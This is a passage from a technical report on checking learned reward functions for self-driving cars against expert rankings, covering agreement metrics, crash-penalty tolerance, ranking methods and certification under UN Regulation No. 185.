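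This is consistent with the finding by Muslimani and colleagues that 12 trajectories gave much the same TAC values as 1,200 in their grid game. They tested whether a small set puts reward functions in roughly the right order, which is easier than determining whether a particular error is rare. Even so, the correlation with the large set varied among the 12-trajectory sets, with an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.105. With 100 trajectories, the standard deviation fell to 0.009.

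### Finding rare situations on purpose

Randomly sampling recorded driving would take far too long to produce enough dangerous scenes. Xu and colleagues describe how Waymo searched for them. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, a program that combined hand-written rules with a language model selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the original distance. The search covered cases such as cyclists losing control, pedestrians stepping out from where the car couldn't see them, and animals or furniture in the road.

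These situations are rare, but their outcomes aren't necessarily severe. Driving past a flock of birds may be rarer than bumping the car in front, but it is usually less serious. Most of the bad outcomes in such a dataset also have to come from alternative trajectories that the car never drove. The recorded road users can't react to these trajectories, so some of the collisions that Waymo's raters see would never have happened, and some of the safe passes might not have been safe.

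Deliberate sampling also changes what the overall score means. Suppose the tester collects 300 ordinary pairs and 300 crash pairs, and the reward gets 99% of the ordinary ones and 80% of the crash ones right. The overall accuracy is 89.5%, but only because the tester chose an even split. If crash pairs make up 1% of pairs in normal driving, reweighting the two groups to their natural shares gives

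$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.80 = 98.8\%$$

This is a fair estimate of accuracy on normal driving, but it again hides errors on crashes, so the tester should report the two groups separately.

Reweighting is more useful within the crash group. If half of the simulated crashes involve pedestrians but far fewer of the expected real ones do, the tester can adjust the shares. Large weights reduce the amount of information in the sample, however. A standard estimate of the effective number of pairs is

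$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The same formula applies to severity weights. With 50 minor crashes at a weight of 1 and ten injury crashes at a weight of 100, the effective number is 1,050²/100,050, or about 11, and the result depends almost entirely on the ten injury crashes. A heavily weighted score therefore needs more serious crashes, not just more pairs.

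### Simulated and imagined crashes

A simulator can supply thousands of crashes, and some of the usual doubts about realism matter less for a ranking check, because the panel will prefer the parked car to a crash even if the simulated bodywork crumples unrealistically. A more serious problem is that a neural-network reward trained on real footage may respond unpredictably to rendered images, so it could rank simulated crashes correctly and real ones wrongly, or the reverse.

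One way to test whether the network scores simulated and recorded driving alike is to rebuild some recorded drives in the simulator, including near-misses, and compare each recording's return with its copy's. If the returns are close, results on simulated crashes are more believable. If copying a safe drive changes its return by more than the difference in return between a crash and a parked car, the simulated pairs can't show much about real driving. The test is still incomplete, because it uses drives without crashes to judge how the network handles crashes.

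*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that learns a reward without any drives, using "imagined trajectories" that are only lists of totals. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features and a plausible range for each. A program then draws random values from those ranges and asks for preferences between pairs of trajectories. It chooses the pairs on which the rewards that fit the answers so far disagree most. Paired trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

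A tester could check a reward on pairs of imagined drives, each described only by its totals. One drive might cover 12 km in 25 minutes without a collision, and the other 12 km in 20 minutes with one collision at 30 km/h. The tester can then include as many collisions as they like without causing any crashes. But this works only for a reward that calculates its return from such totals, which rules out a network that needs camera images as input.

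One of the paper's three tasks was controlling a fleet of automated cars on a simulated highway. A language model labelled the imagined pairs from a realistic written description of the goal. The learned reward had a TAC of 0.95 with the true reward when the goal was only to maximise average speed, but close to zero when the goal balanced speed against safe distances. When a language model wrote the reward directly, the TACs for the same two goals were 0.94 and 0.27. Both methods therefore did poorly on the trade-off between speed and safety, the part of this task that matters most for crashes.

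People did not label any pairs in these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

### What a perfect ranking leaves open

Even if the tester solves all of these problems and finds that a reward orders every crash correctly, the crash penalty could still be almost any size. This is because, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains, applying any increasing function to a set of utilities leaves their order unchanged. Two rewards for a 10 km trip illustrate this.

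| Outcome | Reward C | Reward D |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 10 | 10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | −50 | −1,000,000 |

Rewards C and D both rank the three outcomes with an accuracy of 100% and a TAC of 1, but they would produce very different driving. Suppose a car gets an extra 0.1 points for arriving sooner if it squeezes past a cyclist instead of waiting. Under reward C, a crash scores 60 points less than a safe arrival, so squeezing past increases the expected reward as long as it adds less than 0.1/60, or 1 in 600, to the chance of a crash. Under reward D, the added chance must be below about 1 in 10 million.

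Training a reward on rankings doesn't settle the size either. Soft-TAC, a method that Muslimani and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper, trains a reward to maximise a smooth version of TAC. It replaces the count of correct pairs with the average of

$$y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the curve flattens out. They proved that for noise-free preferences, as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the best possible rewards are exactly those that order every training pair correctly. Rewards C and D are then equally good. At an ordinary setting such as $\alpha = 1$, the curve is already flat at a difference of 50, so training would have practically no reason to lower the crash return any further.

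The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the gap in reward between two outcomes from how often raters disagree about them. If 95% of raters prefer the safe arrival to the parked car, that gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. In reward D, the gap between the parked car and the crash is 100,000 times as large. For the model to infer it from votes, the share of raters who preferred the crash to the parked car would have to be about $e^{-294{,}000}$. No panel could be large enough to measure that share, and a few careless clicks would make the model greatly underestimate how bad the crash is.

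Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same criticism of training language models. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. They also proved that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer. The driving equivalent would be a panel that unanimously prefers gentle braking to rough braking and parking to a crash.

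### The indifference point

Knox and colleagues measure the size of the penalty by asking how risky driving would have to be before the reward ranked staying parked higher. Suppose a car arrives safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. At the indifference point, the average return of driving equals the return of staying parked:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

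Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

For reward C, $p$ is 50/60, or 83.3%. A distance is easier to interpret. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds another half. With a trip length of $L$,

$$\text{km per collision} = L\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac12\right) = L\left(\frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}} + \frac12\right)$$

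The second form, obtained by substituting $p$, shows that what matters is how much worse a crash scores than staying parked, relative to how much better a safe arrival scores. Reward C gives 10 × (50/10 + ½) = 55 km. As a check, five successful trips earn 50 points and the crash loses 50, so driving and staying parked score the same after 5 × 10 + 5 = 55 km. Under this reward, a car that crashed every 60 km would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

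If the other two returns stay the same, the crash return must be −999,995 for the reward to require a million kilometres per collision, which is close to reward D.

The result measures tolerance for crashes and doesn't predict how often they will happen. On an easy road, a car trained on reward C might go far more than 55 km between crashes, because crashing still loses points and avoiding a crash may not lose any. The tolerance matters when driving safely loses points, as with the cyclist, or when the right decision is not to set off.

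The tolerance also depends on trip length. If a trip were 1 km long and the returns stayed the same, reward C's tolerance would be 5.5 km instead of 55 km. The tester should therefore calculate the tolerance for the trips the service will make, using the reward's returns for trips of that length.

### What published rewards tolerate

Only two of the nine published rewards in the survey have an indifference point. The other seven give the parked car the lowest return of the three outcomes, so driving has a higher return than staying parked even when a crash is certain.

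| Task | Crash | Parked | Safe arrival | Trip length | Indifference point | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 40 m | 96.2% | 1.02 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 20 m | 83.5% | 0.11 |

The crowd figure matches a crash return of −2,342. The −515.71 that Knox and colleagues print would give only 0.20 km.

For comparison, they estimated how often American drivers have police-recorded collisions. They multiplied the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, who crash more per kilometre than any other age group, by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Society allows sober teenagers to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the two rates give a very rough idea of the crash risk it accepts. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk teenager. Even the strictest, the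 crowd reward, would favour driving by a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, which implies that the teenager has one collision roughly every 2,000 km.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd reward because the car in that task averages about 5 km/h, and many bumps at that speed would never appear in a police report. The penalty also grows with the square of the impact speed. If the impact came at 36 km/h and nothing else changed, the tolerance would rise to about 45 km per collision, which is still far below 2,000.

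The result for the crowd reward also depends on how long the parked car has to wait. Knox and colleagues let it stand for 120 seconds, losing one point per second. Shortening the wait to 60 seconds halves that loss and raises the tolerance from 1.02 to 3.2 km per collision, so a developer could make the reward look three times as strict without changing the crash penalty.

All nine rewards were hand-written, so the survey doesn't show how learned rewards would compare. The same calculation works for learned rewards as long as the tester can get returns for all three outcomes on the same trip.

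One argument for mild penalties, which also lies behind CaRL's one-point penalty, is that a car that crashes constantly early in training may learn to stay parked if the reward is strict. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This seems right, since the reward is supposed to describe the task, and the task stays the same as the car improves. Because the weights may change during training, the tester must check the ones used at the end.

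### Ranking gambles

To compare a reward's tolerance with the panel's, the tester has to ask the panel about risk. Experts can rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of a safe arrival and a 10% chance of a crash, as well as guaranteed outcomes. Skalse and colleagues draw on a result from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent, they determine the return of every trajectory except for the choice of zero point and unit. For example, if parking is set at 0 and a safe arrival at 10, only one return for a crash is consistent with the person's preferences.

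The 90% gamble is the one that reduced TAC to 0.67 in Muslimani and colleagues' example, which uses the same returns as reward C. The reward misorders this gamble because a 90% chance of success is above reward C's indifference point of 83.3%.

Fixing that disagreement doesn't make the reward safe. If the developer lowers the crash return from −50 to −100, the gamble's average return falls to −1, the reward ranks all four options as people would, and TAC rises to 1. But on 10 km trips, the reward would still rate crashing every 105 km as no worse than parking. Each gamble tests the penalty only up to a certain size. The table shows this for 10 km trips, with a return of 0 for parking and 10 for a safe arrival.

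| Chance of a crash per trip | Km per collision | Parking ranks higher if the crash return is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | −90 |
| 1% | 995 | −990 |
| 0.1% | 9,995 | −9,990 |
| 0.01% | 99,995 | −99,990 |
| 0.001% | 999,995 | −999,990 |

The tester can estimate the crash return without asking the panel to put a number on a crash, by asking at each row of the table whether the panel would rather drive or stay parked. If the panel refuses to drive at a 0.01% chance of a crash but accepts at 0.001%, the crash return should lie between −99,990 and −999,990.

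The answers need to be reported separately from the overall score. One misordered gamble added to 1,000 correctly ordered pairs lowers TAC by only 0.002, so the gambles would barely affect the overall score, just as the crashes barely affect it.

### Judging very small chances

The most important rows are also the hardest to answer. People have no everyday feeling for the difference between a 0.01% chance and a 0.001% chance, and psychologists have long observed that people tend either to ignore very small chances or to give them too much weight. An expert might refuse both gambles or accept both, which would provide little information about how the expert weighs the tenfold difference between them.

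Crash probabilities are easier to judge when they are converted into counts. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make ten 10 km trips a day drives 100,000 km daily. If the chance of a crash is 0.01% per trip, the fleet averages one crash a day, and at 0.001% it averages one every ten days. At reward C's limit of 55 km per collision, it would have about 1,800 a day. But counting crashes across a fleet also changes the question, because the alternative is now to close the whole service instead of cancelling one trip. Someone who accepts a small risk for their own journey may refuse to approve a service that is certain to hurt somebody this month.

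Another approach is to work up to the severe crash in stages, so that no question involves a tiny chance. Suppose the expert finds cancelling a trip exactly as bad as a 1% chance of a minor crash and a 99% chance of a safe arrival. Then the loss from a minor crash, compared with a safe arrival, is 100 times the loss from cancelling. If a minor crash is in turn as bad as a 1% chance of an injury crash and a 99% chance of a safe arrival, the loss from an injury crash is 10,000 times the loss from cancelling. If cancelling scores 0 and a safe arrival scores 10, a minor crash scores −990 and an injury crash −99,990. However, errors multiply across stages. If the ratio from each stage is too low by a factor of two, the injury penalty is too low by a factor of four.

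Whitfill and Slocum ask people how much they would pay instead of using gambles. Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one in more than 25,000 pairs of language model answers. They reported that this took about 6–10% longer per pair than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The labellers never paid, and nobody's safety was at stake, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for crashes. Using it for crashes would also mean asking about tiny chances again, such as what someone would pay to cut a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

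Using the official value of a statistical life avoids asking the panel, but the result depends on what a trip is worth. If arriving is worth $10 more than staying parked and a death costs $11.6 million, the indifference point on 10 km trips is one fatal crash every 11.6 million km. If arriving is worth $100 more, the point moves to one every 1.16 million km. The reward would then allow ten times the risk to a pedestrian because the passenger's trip was more valuable, and a panel that includes pedestrians may well reject that.

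## Checking whether agreement predicts how the trained car drives

A ranking check covers only the drives chosen for it, whereas the learning algorithm tries millions of manoeuvres during training and keeps whichever score highest on the reward function. If the reward function overrates a manoeuvre, the algorithm will tend to find it, even if no expert has ranked a drive that contains it.

Suppose a car reaches a queue at a freeway exit and can either wait or pass the queue on the shoulder. The true return is 10 for waiting and −80 for the shoulder pass. A learned reward gives waiting the correct 10 but gives the shoulder pass 20, so a car trained on it will use the shoulder every time. Only one recorded drive in 10,000 uses the shoulder, so the reward's average error on the data is 100/10,000, or 0.01 points per drive. If the tester draws 1,000 pairs at random from these drives, there is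 an 82% chance that no pair contains a shoulder pass, and TAC can then be a perfect 1.

Regret is the true return lost by training on the wrong reward, here 10 − (−80) = 90 points per drive. The average error alone doesn't determine regret. If the learned reward for the shoulder pass had been −180 instead of 20, the average error would still be 0.01, but the car would wait and the regret would be zero.

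Low error does guarantee low regret under one condition, that the data contain enough of every behaviour available to the car. Let $a$ be the behaviour that is truly best and $b$ the one that the learned reward scores highest, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the reward's errors on them. Training picks $b$ only if the learned reward scores it at least as high as $a$, so the true gap between them can't exceed the two errors added together:

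$$G(a) - G(b) \;\le\; e_a + e_b \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error on the data and $m$ is the rarest behaviour's share of the data. In the example, the limit is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 points, and the actual regret is 90. If shoulder passes made up 1% of the data and the average error were still 0.01, the regret could be at most 1 point.

Real driving data can't meet this condition for whole drives. A car that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating ten times a second has $3^{100}$ possible sequences of actions over ten seconds, so nearly all of them are missing from any dataset. The limit that Gleave and colleagues proved for single steps has the same weakness.

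### Two studies of practitioners

Two small experiments suggest that agreement is still a useful guide in practice. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the grid game about food and water. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% when they also saw each reward's TAC (p = 0.01). Adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95% (p = 0.006). The paper gives no standard errors for these rates.

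The task favoured TAC in two ways. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, which also decided which choice was correct. And in 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the better one avoided hunger for about 30 to 52 of 200 steps on average, while agents trained on the other did so for fewer than two. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people reject rewards that fail almost completely, but it provides little evidence about whether TAC helps them choose between two that both work.

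In the harder 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated moon lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips with the expert's preferences and the returns under their current weights, and six also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents on each finished reward and counted landings on the pad. The average success rate was 63% with the TAC (standard error 0.18) and 20% without it (standard error 0.20), p = 0.0416.

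That p-value is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.083. The 20% comes entirely from one of the five participants without TAC. That participant's reward led to a successful landing 99% of the time, and the other four participants' rewards never did. The result is encouraging, but one more successful reward in that group would have weakened it considerably.

The paper's appendix gives the TAC and success rate of all 11 rewards, which allows a more direct test of whether agreement predicts performance.

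| TAC of the finished reward | Rewards | Landing success, in order of TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.61 | 4 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.62 to 0.68 | 3 | 100%, 99%, 0% |
| 0.73 to 0.81 | 4 | 17%, 60%, 100%, 99% |

In 34 of the 43 pairs of rewards with different success rates (79%), the reward with the higher TAC had the higher success rate. Low TAC scores reliably predicted poor driving here, but middling scores did not predict how well the car drove.

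How much this matters depends on which rewards are on offer. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, use a normalised regret that measures the cost of choosing by a score:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best result} - \text{result of the chosen option}}{\text{best result} - \text{worst result}}$$

Of all 11 rewards, the one with the highest TAC scored 0.81, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.008. Among only the five rewards made without TAC, the highest score was 0.68. Choosing that reward gives a regret of 1, as training on it never produced a landing on the pad.

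Jiang and colleagues studied simulated human drivers rather than rewards, but found a similar mismatch. Scores for how closely the simulated drivers resembled real ones didn't consistently predict how well a car trained among them would drive. The model that best matched real speeds, accelerations and gaps had a crash rate of 63%, while two of the simpler rule-based models never crashed.

A reward can also agree less with the expert yet train better agents, as happened in Lunar Lander. The game's default reward has a TAC of 0.62, and agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. Muslimani and colleagues learned 20 other rewards from the expert's 148 preferences. These had TACs of 0.80 to 0.88, but agents trained on them succeeded 70% of the time with one learning method and 50% with the other.

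One likely reason is that the expert ranked failures as well as successes, for example preferring a quick crash to a crash after a long, fuel-wasting hover. A reward can raise its TAC by ranking such pairs as the expert did, without making a landing more likely. The default reward may also be easier to learn from, which a ranking check doesn't measure.

### How many preferences a prediction needs

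In the grid game, TAC values from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. This shows that the score is stable, but not that it predicts what a trained agent will do.

Ma and colleagues tested whether TAC predicts which trained car is preferred in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They had 400 preferences between cars trained on different rewards. They computed each reward's TAC from a random subset of the preferences, then checked how often the car trained on the higher-scoring reward was the preferred one. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only once the subset contained about 100 preferences.

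Their own system had far fewer preferences. It collected ten in each of four rounds, so even in the last round it could use only 30 to decide which rewards were worth training. They concluded that this filter probably contributed little to their results.

Even 100 preferences may be too few for a driving check. The subsets came from the same 400 preferences that served as the test, so a TAC computed from 100 preferences had already used a quarter of the test answers. The preferences also came from a vision-language model, which agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with each other 79% of the time. A human panel could need more or fewer preferences, depending on how consistent it is.

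In the 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues describe TAC as robust to small samples. They drew random subsets of 25 to 100 from 118 racing preferences and found that the average score barely changed. But random subsets should give about the same average whatever their size. The spread between samples matters more because a tester has only one sample, and smaller samples had a wider spread.

They also computed TAC on shorter segments while keeping the preferences people had given for whole races of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. Segments of at least 500 steps gave similar scores to the full races, but shorter ones didn't. A tester who wants to save computing time could first try the same comparison on a few drives.

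### Training a reward to agree

A developer who wants high agreement can also train the reward to maximise it with Soft-TAC, the smooth version of TAC. Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how it treats pairs that the reward badly misranks.

If the reward scores the drive labeled worse 5 points above the other, the Soft-TAC curve at its standard setting has a slope of about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no influence on training. The cross-entropy loss has a slope of 0.99 at the same point, so the pair still influences training strongly. Ignoring such pairs helps when the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, as the Soft-TAC curve approaches a sharp step, the best reward for noisy labels is the same as for clean ones. Their proof assumes that some reward fits all the clean labels and that each label is wrong less than half the time.

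The drawback is that Soft-TAC can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the reward strongly contradicts. If a partly trained reward scores a crash 5 points higher than a parked car, and only a few pairs in the data contradict that ranking, training may never correct it.

The racing experiments compared cars trained on rewards from the two methods. For fast driving, the team used 56 laps driven by the game's built-in drivers, labelled 1,429 pairs of laps by lap time, and learned a single weight, for progress along the track. For aggressive and timid driving, experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them a few at a time, which gave 118 pairs. The team then learned weights for overtaking and collisions. The table shows averages over all 552 cars in the game.

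| Style | Method | TAC | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Soft-TAC | 0.97 | 270.7 seconds per lap |
| Fast | Cross-entropy | 0.965 | 277.7 seconds per lap |
| Aggressive | Soft-TAC | 0.77 | 24.1 collisions |
| Aggressive | Cross-entropy | 0.56 to 0.69 | 19.0 collisions |
| Timid | Soft-TAC | −0.27 to −0.24 | 1.0 collisions |
| Timid | Cross-entropy | −0.32 to −0.27 | 2.5 collisions |

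Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy on every row, though the differences in collisions are within the range of chance. The fast-driving rewards are the most interesting for validation because their TACs differ by no more than about seven of the 1,429 pairs, yet the trained cars drove very differently. The Soft-TAC reward produced laps seven seconds shorter and left an average of 1.2 laps unfinished, compared with 11 for cross-entropy. The progress weight was about 7 under Soft-TAC and 0.5 under cross-entropy, while the other terms in the reward stayed fixed. Both weights put nearly all the recorded laps in the right order, but the Soft-TAC weight rewarded taking a corner faster much more strongly during training.

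The timid rewards show the opposite. A TAC of −0.27 means that, without ties, the reward orders only about 37% of pairs as the experts do, so a tester would normally reject it. Yet cars trained on it were clearly timid, with one collision per race compared with 4.4 under the game's default reward. This may be partly because the team saved many versions of each car during training and picked those that best fitted the intended style. They did this for every reward, so the comparison is fair, but the results look better than a typical trained car's would.

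If a developer trains a reward to maximise its TAC, that TAC is no longer independent evidence. With few pairs and many weights, it may not be evidence at all. For example, if coin tosses replaced the expert's answers in a test set of 15 pairs, and a reward's eight features varied freely between drives, there would be a 60% chance that some choice of its eight weights matched all 15 answers. With 148 pairs that chance is practically zero, but a neural network has many more weights and can memorise far more pairs.

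Validation therefore needs pairs from scenes that weren't used in training. Muslimani and colleagues also used TAC to decide when to stop fitting each reward, so the pairs used for that decision can't be used for validation either. In a separate test, they used the fast-driving reward, learned from one track, to train cars on a second track with more technical corners. The Soft-TAC reward still gave the fastest laps, at 135.9 seconds, against 136.3 for the default and 137.4 for cross-entropy. This is evidence that the reward carries over to new roads, but the test measured speed, not agreement with experts.

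### A short test with decisive questions

A tester can look for a few questions to which only a good reward would give the right answers, instead of scoring the reward on many pairs. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a robot aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the human's reward, so their test addresses regret directly.

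For example, a reward with two terms could give a return of $w_d$ times the kilometres driven plus $w_c$ times the number of collisions. We can use it to compare a car that arrives after 10 km, one that stays parked and one that crashes after 5 km.

- Preferring the arrival to the parked car requires $10w_d > 0$.
- Preferring the parked car to the crash requires $5w_d + w_c < 0$.

Any weights that satisfy both conditions also rank the arrival above the crash, so the tester doesn't need to ask about that pair. In general, each preference cuts the space of possible weights in two, and the weights that agree with every preference form a region with flat sides. The tester can use a linear program to find and drop the questions that don't affect the region's shape.

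In a grid world where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding water, two such questions were enough to verify any robot that met the method's assumptions. In a simple driving simulator, Brown and colleagues collected up to 100 preferences generated from a known reward function and reduced them to short tests. One six-question test correctly classified every reward function they tried as aligned or misaligned, within a set tolerance. In a pilot study with human answers, the test was right 72% of the time.

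The lower figure makes sense because a car has to answer every question correctly to pass. If the human gave one wrong answer when the test was made, the test will fail cars that are perfectly aligned. Testers using this method should have several experts answer each final question, which is practical when there are only six.

The method makes the strong assumptions that the reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows and that the car always acts to maximise that reward. The features can be complicated, and can even come from a neural network, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of them. But if the reward depends on something outside the tester's list, such as the look of the road surface, correct answers about three drives don't guarantee a correct answer about a fourth. The second assumption often fails too, since training rarely finds the best possible policy.

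The first assumption holds exactly for a short hand-written reward, and a few decisive questions can replace hundreds of pairs. For a learned reward based on camera images, it makes more sense to use these questions alongside the larger test set.

### Ranking policies instead of drives

Wang, Ou and colleagues propose checking whether a reward ranks whole policies correctly (*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, AAAI 2026). To compute their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), they start with the same kind of data as TAC, pairs of trajectories in which one is preferred, and then create a sequence of policies from bad to good.

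First, a learning algorithm studies the preferred trajectories and estimates how good each action would be if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A second program imitates the rejected trajectories, which gives a poor policy $\pi_1$. The method then improves that policy step by step:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{A_k(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here $A_k(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average action in state $s$, according to the expert's estimated values, and $\alpha$ controls the step size. Each step makes actions that the expert would rate highly more common, until the policy drives like the expert. Wang and colleagues proved that every step improves the policy when the estimates are exact, so the order of the policies is known without asking anyone to rank them.

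Finally, the tester runs each policy from the same starting points, calculates its average return under the reward being checked, and measures how well the resulting order matches the known one. PPAC is the average rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. This requires a simulator but no training on the reward, so the tester can reuse the same policies to check many rewards.

The experiments used a grid task and a simulated running robot. The team altered the true reward in several ways and compared the scores.

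| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid task | PPAC, running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

TAC did not detect any of the bonuses, even the large one, which was enough to divert the agent from its task. The test pairs made this likely, because each pair compared a trajectory from a fully trained agent with one from a half-trained agent, and no agent in the set was pursuing the unrelated goal. Adding a few trajectories from an agent that was pursuing it could have lowered TAC as well.

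PPAC assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from a single worse policy. Expert rankings of driving don't fit this assumption. If a panel prefers a minor crash to a severe one, for example, PPAC would treat the minor crash as an example of optimal driving. To avoid this, a tester would have to leave out every pair in which both trajectories are bad, which would remove most of the information about crashes.

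Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PPAC becomes unreliable when there is too little data to estimate the expert's values, and that a high score applies only to situations like those in the data. The policies PPAC creates all lie between the rejected driving and the preferred driving. If neither uses the shoulder, the policies probably won't either, so a reward that overrates passing on the shoulder could still get a high PPAC.

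### Ranking the trained car's own drives

The surest way to find out what training does with a reward is to train on it and show the results to the experts. The whole procedure fits in five steps:

1. Train several policies on the reward from different random starting points, and save some versions from partway through training.
2. Run them in new scenes, and record drives by a human or an earlier policy from the same starting states.
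3. Have the experts rank the drives without knowing which policy produced them.
4. Compare the experts' order with the order of the returns, and add every misordered pair to the test set.
5. Correct the reward, train again and repeat.

The drives by a human or an earlier policy help show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Suppose the experts prefer the human drive to the trained car's. If the reward gives the trained car the higher return, the reward is wrong about that pair. If it gives the human drive the higher return, it agrees with the experts, and training has failed to find driving that the reward scores higher. Changing the reward in the second case could make a good reward worse. Judging the trained car alone can't show whether the reward or the training is at fault, which is Wang and colleagues' main objection to evaluating rewards by training on them.

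Developers will also want to retrain the reward on the misordered pairs, so the tester should first set aside some scenes for the next round of testing.

Ma and colleagues built a largely automatic version of this loop. In each round, the system trained a car on each of the five rewards that passed the TAC filter. A vision-language model then compared all ten pairs of cars, and the system added those preferences to its dataset. One of the researchers also commented on the best car. After four rounds, the final cars met the limits on collisions and leaving the track in all ten runs. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten runs met those limits. One person's comments on a racing game are limited evidence, but the difference is large. It suggests that a person should watch the trained car even when the other steps are automated.

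Re-testing also finds faults efficiently. In the freeway example, a tester would have to watch thousands of recorded drives to see one shoulder pass, but the trained car makes one at every queue, so ten drives would be enough to expose the fault. This works only for behaviour that training makes common. Rare crashes still need the larger samples and deliberate searches described earlier.

The result also depends on the simulator, including how its other drivers behave. If they always brake to let the car in, a policy may learn to force its way into gaps, and the fault may not appear until the car meets traffic that doesn't give way. Jiang and colleagues tested each of their trained cars against every type of simulated driver, not just the type it had trained with. A tester can do the same and send the worst drives to the panel.

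The main obstacle is training time. The game's standard racing agent takes about ten days to train on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues trained the cars in each round for a fifth as long and fully trained only the last one. However, a car that has trained for two days may not have found a loophole that it would find in ten. The experts therefore need to rank the drives of the fully trained car too, even if every earlier round looked good.

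## Using agreement as evidence before certification

No current rule or standard for automated driving requires a developer to validate a learned reward against expert rankings. A developer can still submit results from such a validation to whoever decides whether the car may drive without a human at the wheel, but the results support only a narrow claim.

### What the rules ask for

The newest rules are in UN Regulation No. 185. If one participating country approves a vehicle model under it, the others should in principle accept that approval. The regulation is still legally a draft, although news reports such as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describe the rules as adopted because the UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six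 months later unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

The regulation centres on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A companion text for countries outside this approval system, including the United States, takes the same approach. It sets no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

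That leaves room for unusual evidence, within limits. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Assessors have to judge a safety case's tests for "coverage, consistency, and relevance", and they look at simulation, track and real-world results together. A ranking check tests the reward, not the car, so it can't fill a gap in any of those three kinds of results.

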